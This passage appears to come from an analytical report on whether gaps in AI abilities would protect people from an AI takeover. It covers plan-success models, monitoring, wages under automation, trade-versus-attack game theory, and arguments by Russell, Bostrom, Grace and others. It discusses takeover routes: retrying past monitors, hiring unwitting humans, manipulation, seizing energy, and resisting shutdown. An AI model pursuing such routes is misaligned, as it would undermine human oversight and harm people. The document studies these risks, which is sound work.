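Some sceptics go further and argue that even a brilliant AI system would probably be bad at taking over the world. All complex software has bugs, and developers fix the ones that affect a system's job but have little reason to fix the others. People have similar blind spots. Bobby Fischer became world chess champion while believing absurd conspiracy theories, which didn't affect his chess. An AI system could likewise be superb at its work and very bad at taking over the world, which nobody trained it to do. Its failed attempts would alert people, who would tighten security and make the next attempt harder.

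One reply is that companies do train AI in many of the skills needed for a takeover, though for other purposes. They want systems that can plan strategy, win people over, find security flaws, design machines and run large organisations. Someone who can run a multinational corporation has far more of the skills for seizing power than someone who can only play chess. The weaknesses in AI that developers fix for commercial reasons would include many that might have stopped a takeover.

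Sceptics can answer that no human is close to the best at all these things, so a single AI system is unlikely to be either. This again depends on how correlated the abilities are, and general models have tended to improve at many things at once. The sceptics' better answer is that a rogue system would also have to beat other AI systems, including specialist systems working for people. If that works, however, rival AI stops the takeover, and people are safe only while they control the rivals.

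### A plan as a chain of steps

A simple model shows how much protection a gap could give. Suppose a plan needs n steps, AI succeeds at each with probability p, the steps are independent and a single failure ruins the plan. The probability that the whole plan succeeds is

P = pⁿ

If an AI system has a 99% chance of succeeding at each step, its chance of completing a 100-step plan is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a 1,000-step plan, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. A system that rarely fails at a single step can therefore be nearly certain to fail at a long plan.

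This protection weakens quickly as AI improves. An AI that succeeds at each step with probability 0.99 has an even chance of completing a 69-step plan, and raising that probability to 0.999 gives it the same chance of completing a 693-step plan. Each tenfold drop in the error rate lets AI complete plans about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

If the steps differ in difficulty, the chance of success is the product of their separate probabilities:

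P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If AI has zero probability of completing one step, the product is zero, however good AI is at the rest. This is the purest form of the dependence version. The product also gives some support to the specialist hypothesis, because for a given average it is largest when all the probabilities are equal. Each row of the table describes a plan of 100 steps whose average success rate is 0.99 per step.

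| Success rates across the 100 steps | Chance that the plan succeeds |
| --- | --- |
| All 100 at 0.99 | 37% |
| 90 at 1 and 10 at 0.9 | 35% |
| 98 at 1 and 2 at 0.5 | 25% |
| 99 at 1 and 1 at 0 | 0% |

Mild unevenness makes almost no difference. Only a deep gap offers much protection, and only if the plan has to pass through it.

The model leaves out retries. If AI can notice a failure and try that step once more, its chance of success at each step rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, and its chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 99%. Retrying is easy in hacking, where an agent can try thousands of passwords or flaws, but harder in a laboratory or on a battlefield. Retries don't help with a step at which AI always fails.

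Monitoring can limit an AI's ability to retry failed steps. Suppose each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p, and the AI can keep trying, but each failure has a probability d of alerting someone who ends the plan. Its chance of completing the step is then p / (p + (1 − p)d). With p = 0.99 and 100 steps, the plan still succeeds about 90% of the time if people catch one failure in ten, and 60% if they catch half. Catching every failure lowers this only to 37%, the same as if the AI could not retry. Monitoring works far better if it can also detect successful steps. If each step has an independent 5% chance of exposing the plan, even an AI that never fails has less than a 1% chance of finishing 100 steps undetected. Long plans are therefore risky for the AI, provided that the monitors work and someone acts on what they find.

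Missing abilities also offer less protection when AI has several routes to the same goal. If it has ten independent routes, each with a 5% chance of success, it has about a 40% chance that at least one will work. A step that AI cannot do blocks only the routes that include it, so people are protected only if every route includes such a step. For example, an AI system that cannot build a robot may not need one if it can get what it wants by taking over existing computers.

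Finally, the model assumes that AI must take each step itself. But people can do a step that AI cannot, knowingly or not, and AI can hire them. The warehouse employee who brings Stretch to the container does what the robot cannot, without needing to know where the boxes are going. With human helpers, the zero in the product becomes the chance that somebody will do the step for pay, out of conviction or by mistake. People can keep that chance low only if they can recognise what the step is for and nearly all of them refuse to do it.

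## The view that people stay secure by staying useful

According to a popular argument from economics, people could still earn an income from work even if AI surpassed them in every ability. The argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle David Ricardo used two centuries ago to explain trade between countries.

The economics writer Noah Smith gives a clear version of this view in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, on his blog Noahpinion. He imagines a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but hires the secretary anyway, because typing would take time away from making deals. Smith then applies the same reasoning to *compute*, the computing power that AI runs on. Suppose an AI using a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value an hour doing a doctor's work, while a human doctor produces $200. If the same compute could produce $2,000 an hour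 in electrical engineering, using it for medicine would waste $1,000 an hour. The human should therefore see the patient, even though the AI would produce five times as much value doing so.

Smith wrote this in 2024 and reposted it in 2026. Many readers had thought he was promising everyone a good job, so he clarified that he only called such jobs possible. Those jobs depend on some limit on AI that does not apply to people, such as a shortage of compute.

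### What an hour of work is worth

An example shows why that limit matters. Suppose that in an hour an AI copy can produce 100 analyses or 10 plans, and a person can produce 2 analyses or 1 plan.

| | Analyses per hour | Plans per hour | Analyses given up for one plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI copy | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Person | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The AI is better at both analyses and plans, but it gives up 10 analyses for each plan it makes, while the person gives up only 2, so the person has the comparative advantage in plans. Suppose they agree to trade one plan for 5 analyses. The person spends an hour making a plan and gets 5 analyses for it, when an hour of analysis would have produced 2. The AI spends 3 minutes on those 5 analyses and gets a plan that would have taken it 6 minutes. Both gain, as they would at any rate between 2 and 10 analyses per plan.

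Now suppose anyone can run as many copies of the AI as they like for $1 an hour. Ten plans cost $1 to make, so competition brings the price of a plan down to 10 cents and the price of an analysis down to 1 cent. The person makes one plan an hour and earns 10 cents, which is still better than the 2 cents they would earn from making two analyses. Their 10 cents buys 10 analyses, the best rate Ricardo's argument allows them. The person still gains from trade but can't live on this wage unless food and rent become almost free too.

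All of those gains now go to the person, because a plan costs the buyer 10 cents whether it comes from the person or from another AI copy. This kind of trade gives people work but no bargaining power, since if the person refuses, the buyer can run a copy for six more minutes at no extra cost.

The same reasoning gives a general ceiling on wages. If an hour of AI costs r, and a person produces hᵢ per hour at task i where the AI produces aᵢ, the most the person can earn per hour is

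w = r × max(hᵢ / aᵢ)

In the example, the ratio is 1/50 for analyses and 1/10 for plans, so the wage can be at most a tenth of the AI's hourly cost. For a person to earn $20 an hour, an hour of AI would have to cost at least $200. If the AI in the example became ten times faster at both tasks at the same hourly cost, the wage would fall to 1 cent. Wages have a ceiling like this for every task except those that AI cannot do at all.

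### Whether AI labour stays scarce

Smith and his critics mostly disagree about r, the cost of an hour of AI. He argues that no amount of compute will make r negligible, because more AI makes society richer, richer people want more of everything, and so the value of AI's best uses keeps rising "without limit".

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which compute can eventually do every kind of work and its supply keeps growing. In the basic model, the value of a unit of compute settles at a constant level above zero. Wages also settle, at no more than the value of the compute needed to do the same work. This supports Smith against anyone who expects wages to fall to zero, but it contradicts his claim that the cost of using AI rises forever. An extension in which AI also does science is more favorable to Smith. Technology then makes each unit of compute more productive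 over time, and wages can keep rising, though more slowly than the economy grows.

Restrepo also works out which jobs people would keep. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot grow indefinitely without either more of that work or its price exploding. Likely examples are producing energy, delivering goods and keeping order. He calls other work supplementary, and it may include crafts, hospitality and academic economics. He proves that AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, alone or alongside people. If only people did some of it, a fixed number of workers would hold back the rest of the economy, so using compute for that work would pay extremely well. Some supplementary work may still be done only by people, but only because it pays too little to be worth automating.

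Workers would therefore lose the leverage that comes from doing essential work, since a strike by potters, for example, would not stop the power stations. Labour's share of income would also fall towards zero. Restrepo's highest figure for a human brain is 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 10²⁸ for eight billion people, and he cites an estimate that computers could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. He writes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that in the world he models "we would not be missed".

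Yet Restrepo also shows that total wages need not fall below their level before AI. Some workers could set up a zone without AI and produce exactly what they used to. In a competitive economy they would do this if it paid better, so their combined wages outside the zone must be at least as high as they would be inside it. Individual workers can still lose, and the argument assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources and that people are free to set up the zone.

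Wages can be a misleading guide to how long people will stay useful. Restrepo finds that if better algorithms set the pace of automation, workers whose tasks AI can't yet do earn a premium, which disappears abruptly when AI learns the last of those tasks. In a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which Smith cites, human wages also drop suddenly when machines take over the last task. High pay may therefore mean that an ability AI lacks is valuable, but it doesn't mean that AI will continue to lack it, and if anything it gives people a reason to try to automate it.

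### Competition for land and energy

The person earning 10 cents an hour can buy plenty of analyses but also has to eat. Matthew Barnett argues in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) that scarce resources could make that impossible. He uses a standard formula for output Y, with technology A, labour L, capital K and land W:

Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ, where a + b + c = 1

Labour here includes AI that can replace human workers. Because land is fixed, multiplying both labour and capital by g multiplies the wage by g⁻ᶜ. If c is 0.1, for example, a thousandfold increase in both halves the wage, and technology must double to restore it.

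Barnett thinks technology could keep up for many years but not forever. If productivity grew by just 1% a year, it would multiply by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, wages fall towards the cost of keeping a worker going. Before the Industrial Revolution, that meant human subsistence. When wages went any lower, people starved, and the shortage of workers pushed pay back up. With AI copies, their running costs would set the new floor. Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below human subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. The mechanism is sound, but the dates depend on how fast technology improves, which his formula does not predict.

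Smith concedes much of this. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but when cars arrived, the land and time needed to keep horses became more valuable in other uses, so people sent them to slaughter. Humans don't need compute, but they do need energy, and the owners of AI could bid up energy prices until others can't afford food.

Smith thinks most governments would step in before that happened, and he now favours laws that stop data centres from using too much of the land and energy people need. He may well be right about democratic governments. But this reverses the argument, because people in his scenario stay useful only as long as they control how much AI there is. He also says he assumes people own the AI, and he lists AI demanding to own itself among his worries.

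Low wages need not mean poverty. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to push wages down, perhaps below subsistence, but to make most people much better off because they also have income from investments. A retired shareholder can live very well without working. But such people are secure because of what they own, and someone has to enforce their ownership.

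### Teams of people against AI

The person in the worked example is alone, but people usually work in teams, and a team can be much better than its members. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind paper, model this with coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers, who score 1 and 9. A firm's *competence* L is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores in the two skills, ȳ₁ and ȳ₂:

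L = 2 / (1/ȳ₁ + 1/ȳ₂)

Low scores pull down the harmonic mean, so a coder or a writer alone has a competence of 1.8. Together, they average 5 in both skills and have a competence of 5. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence". Copies of a single AI model can't achieve it, because they have the same weaknesses.

The table adds two AI systems. Their scores are illustrations and do not come from the paper.

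| Who does the work | Coding | Writing | Competence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coder alone | 9 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Writer alone | 1 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Coder and writer | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Weaker AI | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Stronger AI | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The weaker AI beats each person but loses to the pair, so an AI can be ahead of every individual on this measure and still lose to an organisation. The stronger AI beats the pair, although the coder is still better at coding and the writer is still better at writing. Teaming up with the stronger AI doesn't help either. The coder and the AI together average 7.5 and 3.5, which gives a competence of about 4.8, less than the AI has alone. Experiments are needed to show how real teams of people and AI perform. An AI with equal scores in both skills overtakes the pair at 5 but does not dominate either specialist until it reaches 9, so between those scores the gap premise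 is true and the human team still loses.

Competence is only half of the model. The other half is *coordination*, which determines how output per worker changes as a firm grows. Larger firms can divide up the work more finely, but their members spend more time in meetings and lose information when they hand work over. If average coordination is c, and c is below 1, output per worker peaks when the firm has

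m = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

members. The coders and writers have a coordination of 0.75, so their best firm has six people. At 0.95 the best size would be 34. Above 1 there is no best size, and output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows.

Imas and colleagues call AI *supercompetent* if it is better than every human at every productive skill. They call it *supercooperative* if an all-AI firm's productivity per copy keeps rising without limit as the firm grows. An AI system could be either without being the other, so it could be supercooperative while people remained better at some tasks.

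Coordination can make up for weaker skills well before that point. In one of their simulations, the AI's coordination gradually improves while its coding and writing scores stay at 4, like those of the weaker AI in the table, and people's abilities stay the same. People can earn 1 elsewhere, and an AI copy also costs 1. When the AI's coordination reaches about 0.85, all-AI firms become cheaper than human ones, and the number of people employed as coders and writers drops from twelve to zero.

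In the main example, people can earn only 0.25 elsewhere, so they keep working for less. Coders and writers earn 4.15 without AI, 2.90 once AI matches the average person working alone, and 0.39 once it is supercompetent. In this model, AI is superintelligent if it beats every person at both tasks and at coordination and is also supercooperative. When AI just passes that threshold, comparative advantage still keeps people employed, as Smith would predict, but they have lost most of their income.

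Imas and colleagues warn that these scenarios are not forecasts, and they do not consider what happens to jobs if superintelligence improves further. Today's AI is also poor at teamwork. In tests they cite, systems of several AI agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks, for reasons such as losing information in handovers. The model is most useful for showing that people's lead in individual skills can be worth very little if AI organises itself better.

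### Trading and taking

Ricardo's theorem compares trading with not trading. It doesn't cover one side taking the other's goods, because it assumes that both sides own what they have and exchange it peacefully. People who control their future can secure those conditions, so an argument that people will stay in control can't assume them without justification.

In the worked example, suppose the land and energy that keep one person alive could run one AI copy instead. An AI would get at most one plan for each hour the person works if it traded with them, but ten if it took the land and energy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, makes this kind of objection with the example of horses, and *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a post on LessWrong, discusses the assumption behind it. The theorem shows that a horse's work has some value to a trading partner,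 but not that the work is worth more than the horse's hay.

The best attempt to get from trade to safety is by Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that both sides have more to gain from peace. Their model uses these payoffs, and an attack by either side ends the game:

| | AI attacks | AI trades |
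| --- | --- | --- |
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People trade | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3 each, then another round |

A successful attack yields 5,000 once. Trade yields only 3 a round, but after 1,667 rounds it has yielded more than an attack would have. Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade promotes peace among people. For example, Indian cities with a long history of Hindu-Muslim trade have less religious violence today, and Israelis were more likely to vote for peace if researchers had given them the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks.

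Their result depends on how much AI discounts the future and on whether either side expects an attack. They leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just require more rounds. But if each round is worth δ times as much as the one before, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Below that, no number of rounds is enough. If a round takes a day, AI can discount the future by up to about 24% a year and still prefer trade, but if a round takes a month, the limit is under 1%. Even if AI is patient enough, a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so mutual attack remains a stable outcome even when both would prefer peace.

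The most doubtful number is the AI's payoff of 3 per round. If AI can make copies of itself to do people's work at the same cost, it gains almost nothing from trade, as in the 10-cent example. Salib and Goldstein recognise that their proposal fails if human labour loses its value to AI. They argue that trade could last very long if AI is short of chips, which people don't need to survive. If it is short of energy, they expect it to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They would also deny AI the right to reproduce freely, because large numbers of cooperating copies could remove its reasons for keeping the peace. That is sensible, but it requires someone to be able to stop AI from copying itself, which is already a large part of control.

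Suppose AI does keep wanting what people produce. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks how a selfish superintelligence would then treat people who can neither punish it nor escape. It could take everything now, for a gain of S, but demoralised people would then produce only s for it in each later period. Or it could take a moderate T every period and leave people enough to keep working. If it values the next period at δ times the present one, it prefers the moderate option when

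δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

For example, if S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, δ has to be at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, and he sees this as good news. He argues that it would then rule as a "rational autocrat" and might even look after people's health and education to get more out of them.

In this model, however, the superintelligence never trades with people, because taxing something is better for it than paying for it whenever the owner can't resist. Comparative advantage still explains why human work is worth taxing. Thompson adds that the same logic applies to slavery, with a rational slave-owner in place of the autocrat.

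He does find one case in which a superintelligence would pay people even though they can't punish it. If it has only one chance to take what they make, they can refuse to make more than they need to survive unless it pays in advance, because it can't steal goods that don't exist yet. This works only if people hold out together and the superintelligence has no cheaper source, such as AI copies that can do the same work for 10 cents, and no way to force people to work.

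## The view that uneven abilities protect no one

Thompson's superintelligence rules people even though they can still make things it wants. Stuart Russell thinks people already have similar control over chimpanzees. He uses this example in *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book about keeping AI under control, to argue against Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" has no meaning.

Russell argues that, by Kelly's reasoning, "smarter than a chimpanzee" would be meaningless too, because chimpanzees have better short-term memory than humans. He calls this "cold comfort" to chimpanzees and to all the species that people have already wiped out.

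The chimpanzee example disproves the rule that anyone who is not surpassed at everything stays in control. But one exception is weak evidence of how often the rule fails, so it doesn't show that people will probably lose control to AI that is ahead on most abilities. Someone who expects people to stay in control can still hold that a lead in some abilities usually helps them do so.

Russell argues separately that the danger is real. He expects people to give machines objectives that leave out things people care about. A capable machine would then have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't achieve its objective when it is off. These arguments are about what AI would try to do, while the chimpanzee example is only about whether a few human strengths would be enough to stop it. Russell also complains that sceptics have not explained why superintelligent AI will "necessarily"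 remain under human control. This is a fair complaint against anyone who promises certainty, but a sceptic may claim only that control is likely.

### Is the example true?

Russell's remark about digits appears to refer to a 2007 experiment by Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa at Kyoto University. Five different numerals between 1 and 9 appeared at random places on a touch screen. White squares then covered them, and the participant had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. According to Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown*, university students and a young chimpanzee called Ayumu both succeeded about 80% of the time when the numerals were visible for 650 milliseconds. At 210 milliseconds, the students' success rate fell to about 40%, while Ayumu's was still nearly 80%.

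The comparison was unfair because Ayumu had practised for many sessions and the students had not practised. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, gave two people practice, and both became as accurate as Ayumu. Two people are a small sample, but enough to show that humans can reach that accuracy.

Ayumu may still be ahead on a harder version of the task. Roberts and Quillinan, in *The Chimp Challenge*, cite a report of chimpanzees succeeding 80% of the time with eight numerals shown for 210 milliseconds. They turned the task into an online game, and about 170 people played some 16,500 rounds. With nine numerals at 210 milliseconds, people succeeded in only 75 of 2,347 attempts, or about 3%. On five numerals, the best 66 players averaged within 5% of Ayumu's score. That comparison favors the players, because they were picked for doing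 well on five numerals, and because the game always used the numerals 1 to 5, without the gaps that made the original harder.

Most of these players had little practice, since half completed 24 rounds or fewer. But *Primate Memory* reports that Matsuzawa's team also let people repeat the test many times, and that nobody matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy on nine numerals.

So one chimpanzee is probably better than people at one very specific task. The broader claim that chimpanzees have better short-term memory than people looks doubtful. Collins reviews the dispute in *Humans 1, Chimps 0* and rejects the claim because chimpanzees' working memory holds only about two digits, fewer than an adult human's. A 2019 study, described in SEED Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory*, found that chimpanzees did about as well as seven-year-old children on a memory task that didn't require long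 training.

Russell's argument still holds, because it needs only one ability at which a species under human control is better than people. Many physical abilities qualify. In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares mention the peregrine falcon, which dives at 240 miles an hour, and the sperm whale, which can dive miles deep. Kelly could object that his claim is about minds, but his own example of the squirrel's memory for acorns is a mental ability, and it would have supported Russell's argument better than the chimpanzee. People still decide which woods to cut down, even though squirrels have this ability.

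Yudkowsky and Soares use the falcon and the whale to make a different point. People have built machines that fly faster than falcons and dive deeper than whales, without any change in the human body. If AI can make up for its weaknesses in a similar way, it matters less which abilities it has at the start.

### How a lead in one ability could spread

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used gorillas to make a similar argument five years before Russell. In *Superintelligence*, first published in 2014, Bostrom (2016) observes that the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. He also goes further than Russell by asking which abilities an AI system would need to take control. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lists the six "superpowers" he identifies.

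| Superpower | What AI could use it for |
| --- | --- |
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and talking its way out of human control |
| Hacking | Stealing money and hardware, and escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance systems and space transport |
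| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the rest of the plan |

Governments and AI companies now have their own lists of dangerous capabilities, but Bostrom adds to his the claim that an AI might start with only some of these abilities and use them to get the others. For instance, a system that was very good at AI research could build itself social skills. Bostrom says that once a system can increase its own intelligence, all other intellectual abilities are within its "indirect reach". Members of the reading group suggested more routes in *Superintelligence 8*. A very persuasive AI could get human researchers to improve it, and one that was good at hacking could steal the money to pay them.

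Indirect links make it much more likely that AI with one of the six superpowers can gain the rest. Suppose each pair has an independent 50% chance of being linked, so that having either superpower is enough to gain the other. The chance that the first superpower is linked directly to all five others is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. But AI can also go step by step, for example from hacking to money and from money to research. The 15 pairs give 2¹⁵ = 32,768 equally likely patterns of links, and in 26,704 of them, or about 81%, AI can reach all six superpowers from any starting point. If each link has only a 20% chance, the chance of gaining all six is 0.03% through direct links alone and 9% when AI can go step by step.

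The 50% figure is invented, and the calculation leaves out time, opposition and the chance that people notice one of the steps. But if Bostrom is right about the links, a measured gap in AI's abilities is weak evidence about what AI could do a year later.

But he counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of global civilisation. An AI system that hacked better than any human would not qualify if all the world's security teams, with their own AI, could keep it out. An AI system with a smaller lead in one ability might also use it to gain others, but more slowly, and people can use their own advantages in the same way, starting with nearly all the money, computers and legal authority.

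Bostrom also argues that strength in a few narrow areas could be enough for an agent to eventually take over much of the accessible universe. He thinks human intelligence is already enough. But his argument assumes that the agent is patient, careful about threats to its own existence and free of opponents. People would be the opponents, so the argument covers what AI could do after winning a conflict with people and doesn't help to show that AI would win.

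### What people would still be better at

Yudkowsky and Soares set out the most developed recent version of this view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement. The supplement page *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025) distinguishes two levels of ability. *Superhuman* AI does better than the most competent people across a wide range of difficult tasks, though top humans may still be ahead on a few. *Superintelligent* AI is so far ahead that neither individuals nor groups can compete with it in any practically important domain. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that AI must beat people at everything to be dangerous.

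The book's takeover scenario begins with AI systems that are only slightly superhuman. Yudkowsky and Soares call superintelligence "plausibly overkill", because AI would not need to be that clever to cause human extinction. So on their view, AI could still lack some human abilities when people lose control.

*Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?* doesn't say which few tasks people would still do better, and treats the question as not very important. It compares a composer with a sister who writes better novels. It is hard to say which is smarter, but if one sibling were better at one thing and the other at two thousand, it would seem silly to call them equals.

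That is right about intelligence, but you can't tell who has control by counting skills. A jailer could be worse than a prisoner at two thousand things and still have the key. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to recognise this, since they go on to predict that AI will surpass people at skills "of immense practical importance". Their argument depends mostly on that prediction, and the example of the siblings doesn't support it.

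Yudkowsky and Soares settle the matter for superintelligence by definition, since an AI would not count as superintelligent if people could still compete with it in some important domain. On the separate question of whether anyone can build such a system, *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* concedes that intelligence is not a single quantity, that gains in intelligence may not bring matching gains in power, and that abilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that there is no reason for these limits to lie close to the human level. This is a good reply to anyone who expects AI to stall at about human level across the board, but a weaker one to someone who expects it to stall at one crucial ability.

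They also expect any period of mixed strengths to be temporary. *The Problem*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares leads, predicts that weak AI will have "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills", and that strong AI will fall well outside the human range. It gives the example of the board game Go, where within a year AI went from never having beaten even the weakest professionals in a match to never losing a match to the best. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it is one of the easiest areas for AI to improve that quickly.

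### Chimpanzees did not build people

The most obvious difference between the two cases is that people are building AI, while chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved. AI companies can test their systems, choose which ones to keep and switch them off, which chimpanzees couldn't do with early humans. The companies also own the computers these systems run on.

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that intelligence is only one of the things that help someone gain power. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also help, and AI may have none of them. If people own AI systems, the income from the systems' work goes to the owners. Without legal rights, the systems would be at a disadvantage in trade and politics.

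This difference is large enough that we can't simply infer our fate from the chimpanzees'. But it doesn't guarantee our safety, because ownership protects the owner only while someone can enforce it. The sultans of medieval Egypt bought slave soldiers, the Mamluks, and had them trained from boyhood. In 1250 a group of these soldiers killed the sultan, and the Mamluks then ruled Egypt for more than 250 years. Like the chimpanzee example, this case shows that a rule can fail, but not how often it does. People have also owned bulls and horses for thousands of years, and these animals have never taken control from their owners.

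Owners can also choose to give up their position. In one of Grace's scenarios, AI systems can't vote, hold property or earn wages, and most people distrust them. But the systems speak very persuasively and claim to be an oppressed minority, which creates a constant risk that people will willingly hand them power.

If ownership does keep people in control, it would be because they got there first and hold the property, not because AI lacks certain abilities. People could have that advantage even if AI were better at everything. So the objection narrows Russell's conclusion about how much danger people are in, but doesn't affect his point that being better at something doesn't protect anyone.

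### Power from culture and cooperation

Grace has a deeper objection to the comparison between species. Bostrom and Russell suggest that humans came to dominate other species because of their intelligence. She replies that an individual human mind achieves almost nothing without a society. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from what millions of other people worked out and passed on, and from systems such as banks and the internet that help people cooperate.

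An AI system slightly smarter than a person should therefore not be expected to outdo humanity. The Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people and several years to build the first atomic bombs, even with John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people of the century, working on it. Grace argues that anyone who expects a somewhat superhuman AI to invent better weapons by itself is "off by a factor of about a hundred thousand".

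She allows for an exception in fields where success depends entirely on the best individual. If no mathematician can solve a problem, society can't solve it either, so an AI only slightly better than the best mathematician is ahead of everyone. The Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to resolve for 167 years, may be an example. But few routes to power depend on the best individual in this way.

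The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, makes a related objection to Bostrom. Brains grew far more before humans appeared than between apes and humans, yet that earlier growth brought no comparable jump in power. Bostrom had compared the relation between a superintelligence and a human to that between a human and a mouse, and Davis asks what happens if it is more like that between an elephant and a mouse. Grace similarly notes that elephants do not rule gnats. She also finds only a weak link between intelligence and power among people. Someone with an IQ of 130 apparently earns only $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone with an average IQ.

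These examples show that one side can be much cleverer without either side controlling the other, a possibility that Russell's example obscures. But the elephant is a poor analogy for AI, because an elephant can't read a library or pass on what it has learned to a thousand copies of itself. If culture is what made humans powerful, an AI that absorbs and shares knowledge better than people do should worry us more than one that is merely clever.

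Grace largely agrees. Her best guess is that AI would "easily do better than humans" at taking in humanity's stored knowledge and at coordinating, which would make it stronger than comparing individual minds suggests. She has some doubts, because people also learn by copying habits and working alongside each other, and much of that knowledge is not on the internet.

Her objection is therefore a good reason to think a sudden takeover by one moderately superhuman system is much less likely, but it is a weaker argument against a takeover by large numbers of systems working together. She thinks the outcome depends on the total amount of thinking that AI does. In her view, AI systems that together amounted to slightly more than one von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems equal to a million human civilisations probably could. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on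 Hugging Face, so the relevant comparison is already between groups. She concludes that human extinction from AI is a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

### Do cleverer species wipe out others?

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues dispute the biology behind the comparison. They accept that humans have driven less intelligent species to extinction, but know of no other species that has done so. Plants, however, may have helped to wipe out many species that were probably more intelligent than they were. In the Late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, plants spread and diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere. Scientists believe this helped to cause a mass extinction that killed three-quarters of all species.

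This is a good reason not to assume that intelligence decides which species survive. But it is no reassurance to people who rely on their remaining strengths. The animals that died out could do many things no plant can, such as swim and hunt, and this didn't save them. The Devonian extinction is another counterexample to the rule Russell was attacking. It also suggests that AI could do people great harm by changing the conditions they live in, without beating them in any contest.

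Richards and colleagues also argue that one species wipes out another by competing with it for resources, hunting it or changing its environment. They think none of these applies to today's AI, because people supply its energy, chips and data centres. A superintelligence would presumably notice that it needed people and try to keep them alive. They admit that this would change if mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and data centres all ran without people. They expect reaching that point to be a long process, with many "natural checkpoints" at which people could step in.

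The argument that AI needs people supports human survival much better than it supports human control. Richards and colleagues say people are as fundamental to AI as oxygen-producing plants are to people. But people cut down, breed and farm plants as they like, and depending on plants doesn't put people under their control. AI that needed human workers would have a reason to keep enough of them alive and working, roughly as Thompson's autocrat does.

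The checkpoints are more promising, because at each one people could refuse to automate the next step. To refuse, they would have to see what the step leads to and give up the profits from it. Richards and colleagues also consider whether AI could manipulate people into building power plants or deploying weapons for it. They recommend teaching people about AI and developing software to detect manipulation, much as companies now defend themselves against fraudulent emails. Those measures should help against today's systems. But an AI that was much better at persuasion than any human fraudster could still persuade people to approve each step towards full automation.

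## The view that gaps in AI ability must be kept on purpose

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, doubts that people will refuse to automate the last steps unless governments require it. The institute is a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) expects known techniques to close most of the gaps in AI's abilities, so he does not count on AI staying weak at anything. He proposes that people decide which gaps to keep and then stop companies from closing them.

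On this view, the permanence premise becomes a policy of keeping a gap open rather than a prediction that it will stay open. The gap doesn't have to last by itself if people can maintain it, as the Dutch maintain their dykes.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

AGI usually stands for artificial general intelligence, but Aguirre also reads the letters as autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system is autonomous if it acts with little outside direction, general if it can handle a broad range of tasks, and intelligent if it does cognitive tasks well. When he wrote, only people combined all three at a high level. He thinks a machine that combined them at or above the level of top experts could replace people entirely and would very probably escape their control.

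People still have a role when a machine lacks one of these properties. A self-driving car is autonomous and may drive very well, but it can only drive. A general system that only answers questions has no effect until someone uses the answers. A personal assistant may be autonomous and general, but people can control it if it isn't very capable. Aguirre calls AI that remains a controllable tool "Tool AI" and would let companies keep building it, with more care when a system has two of the properties.

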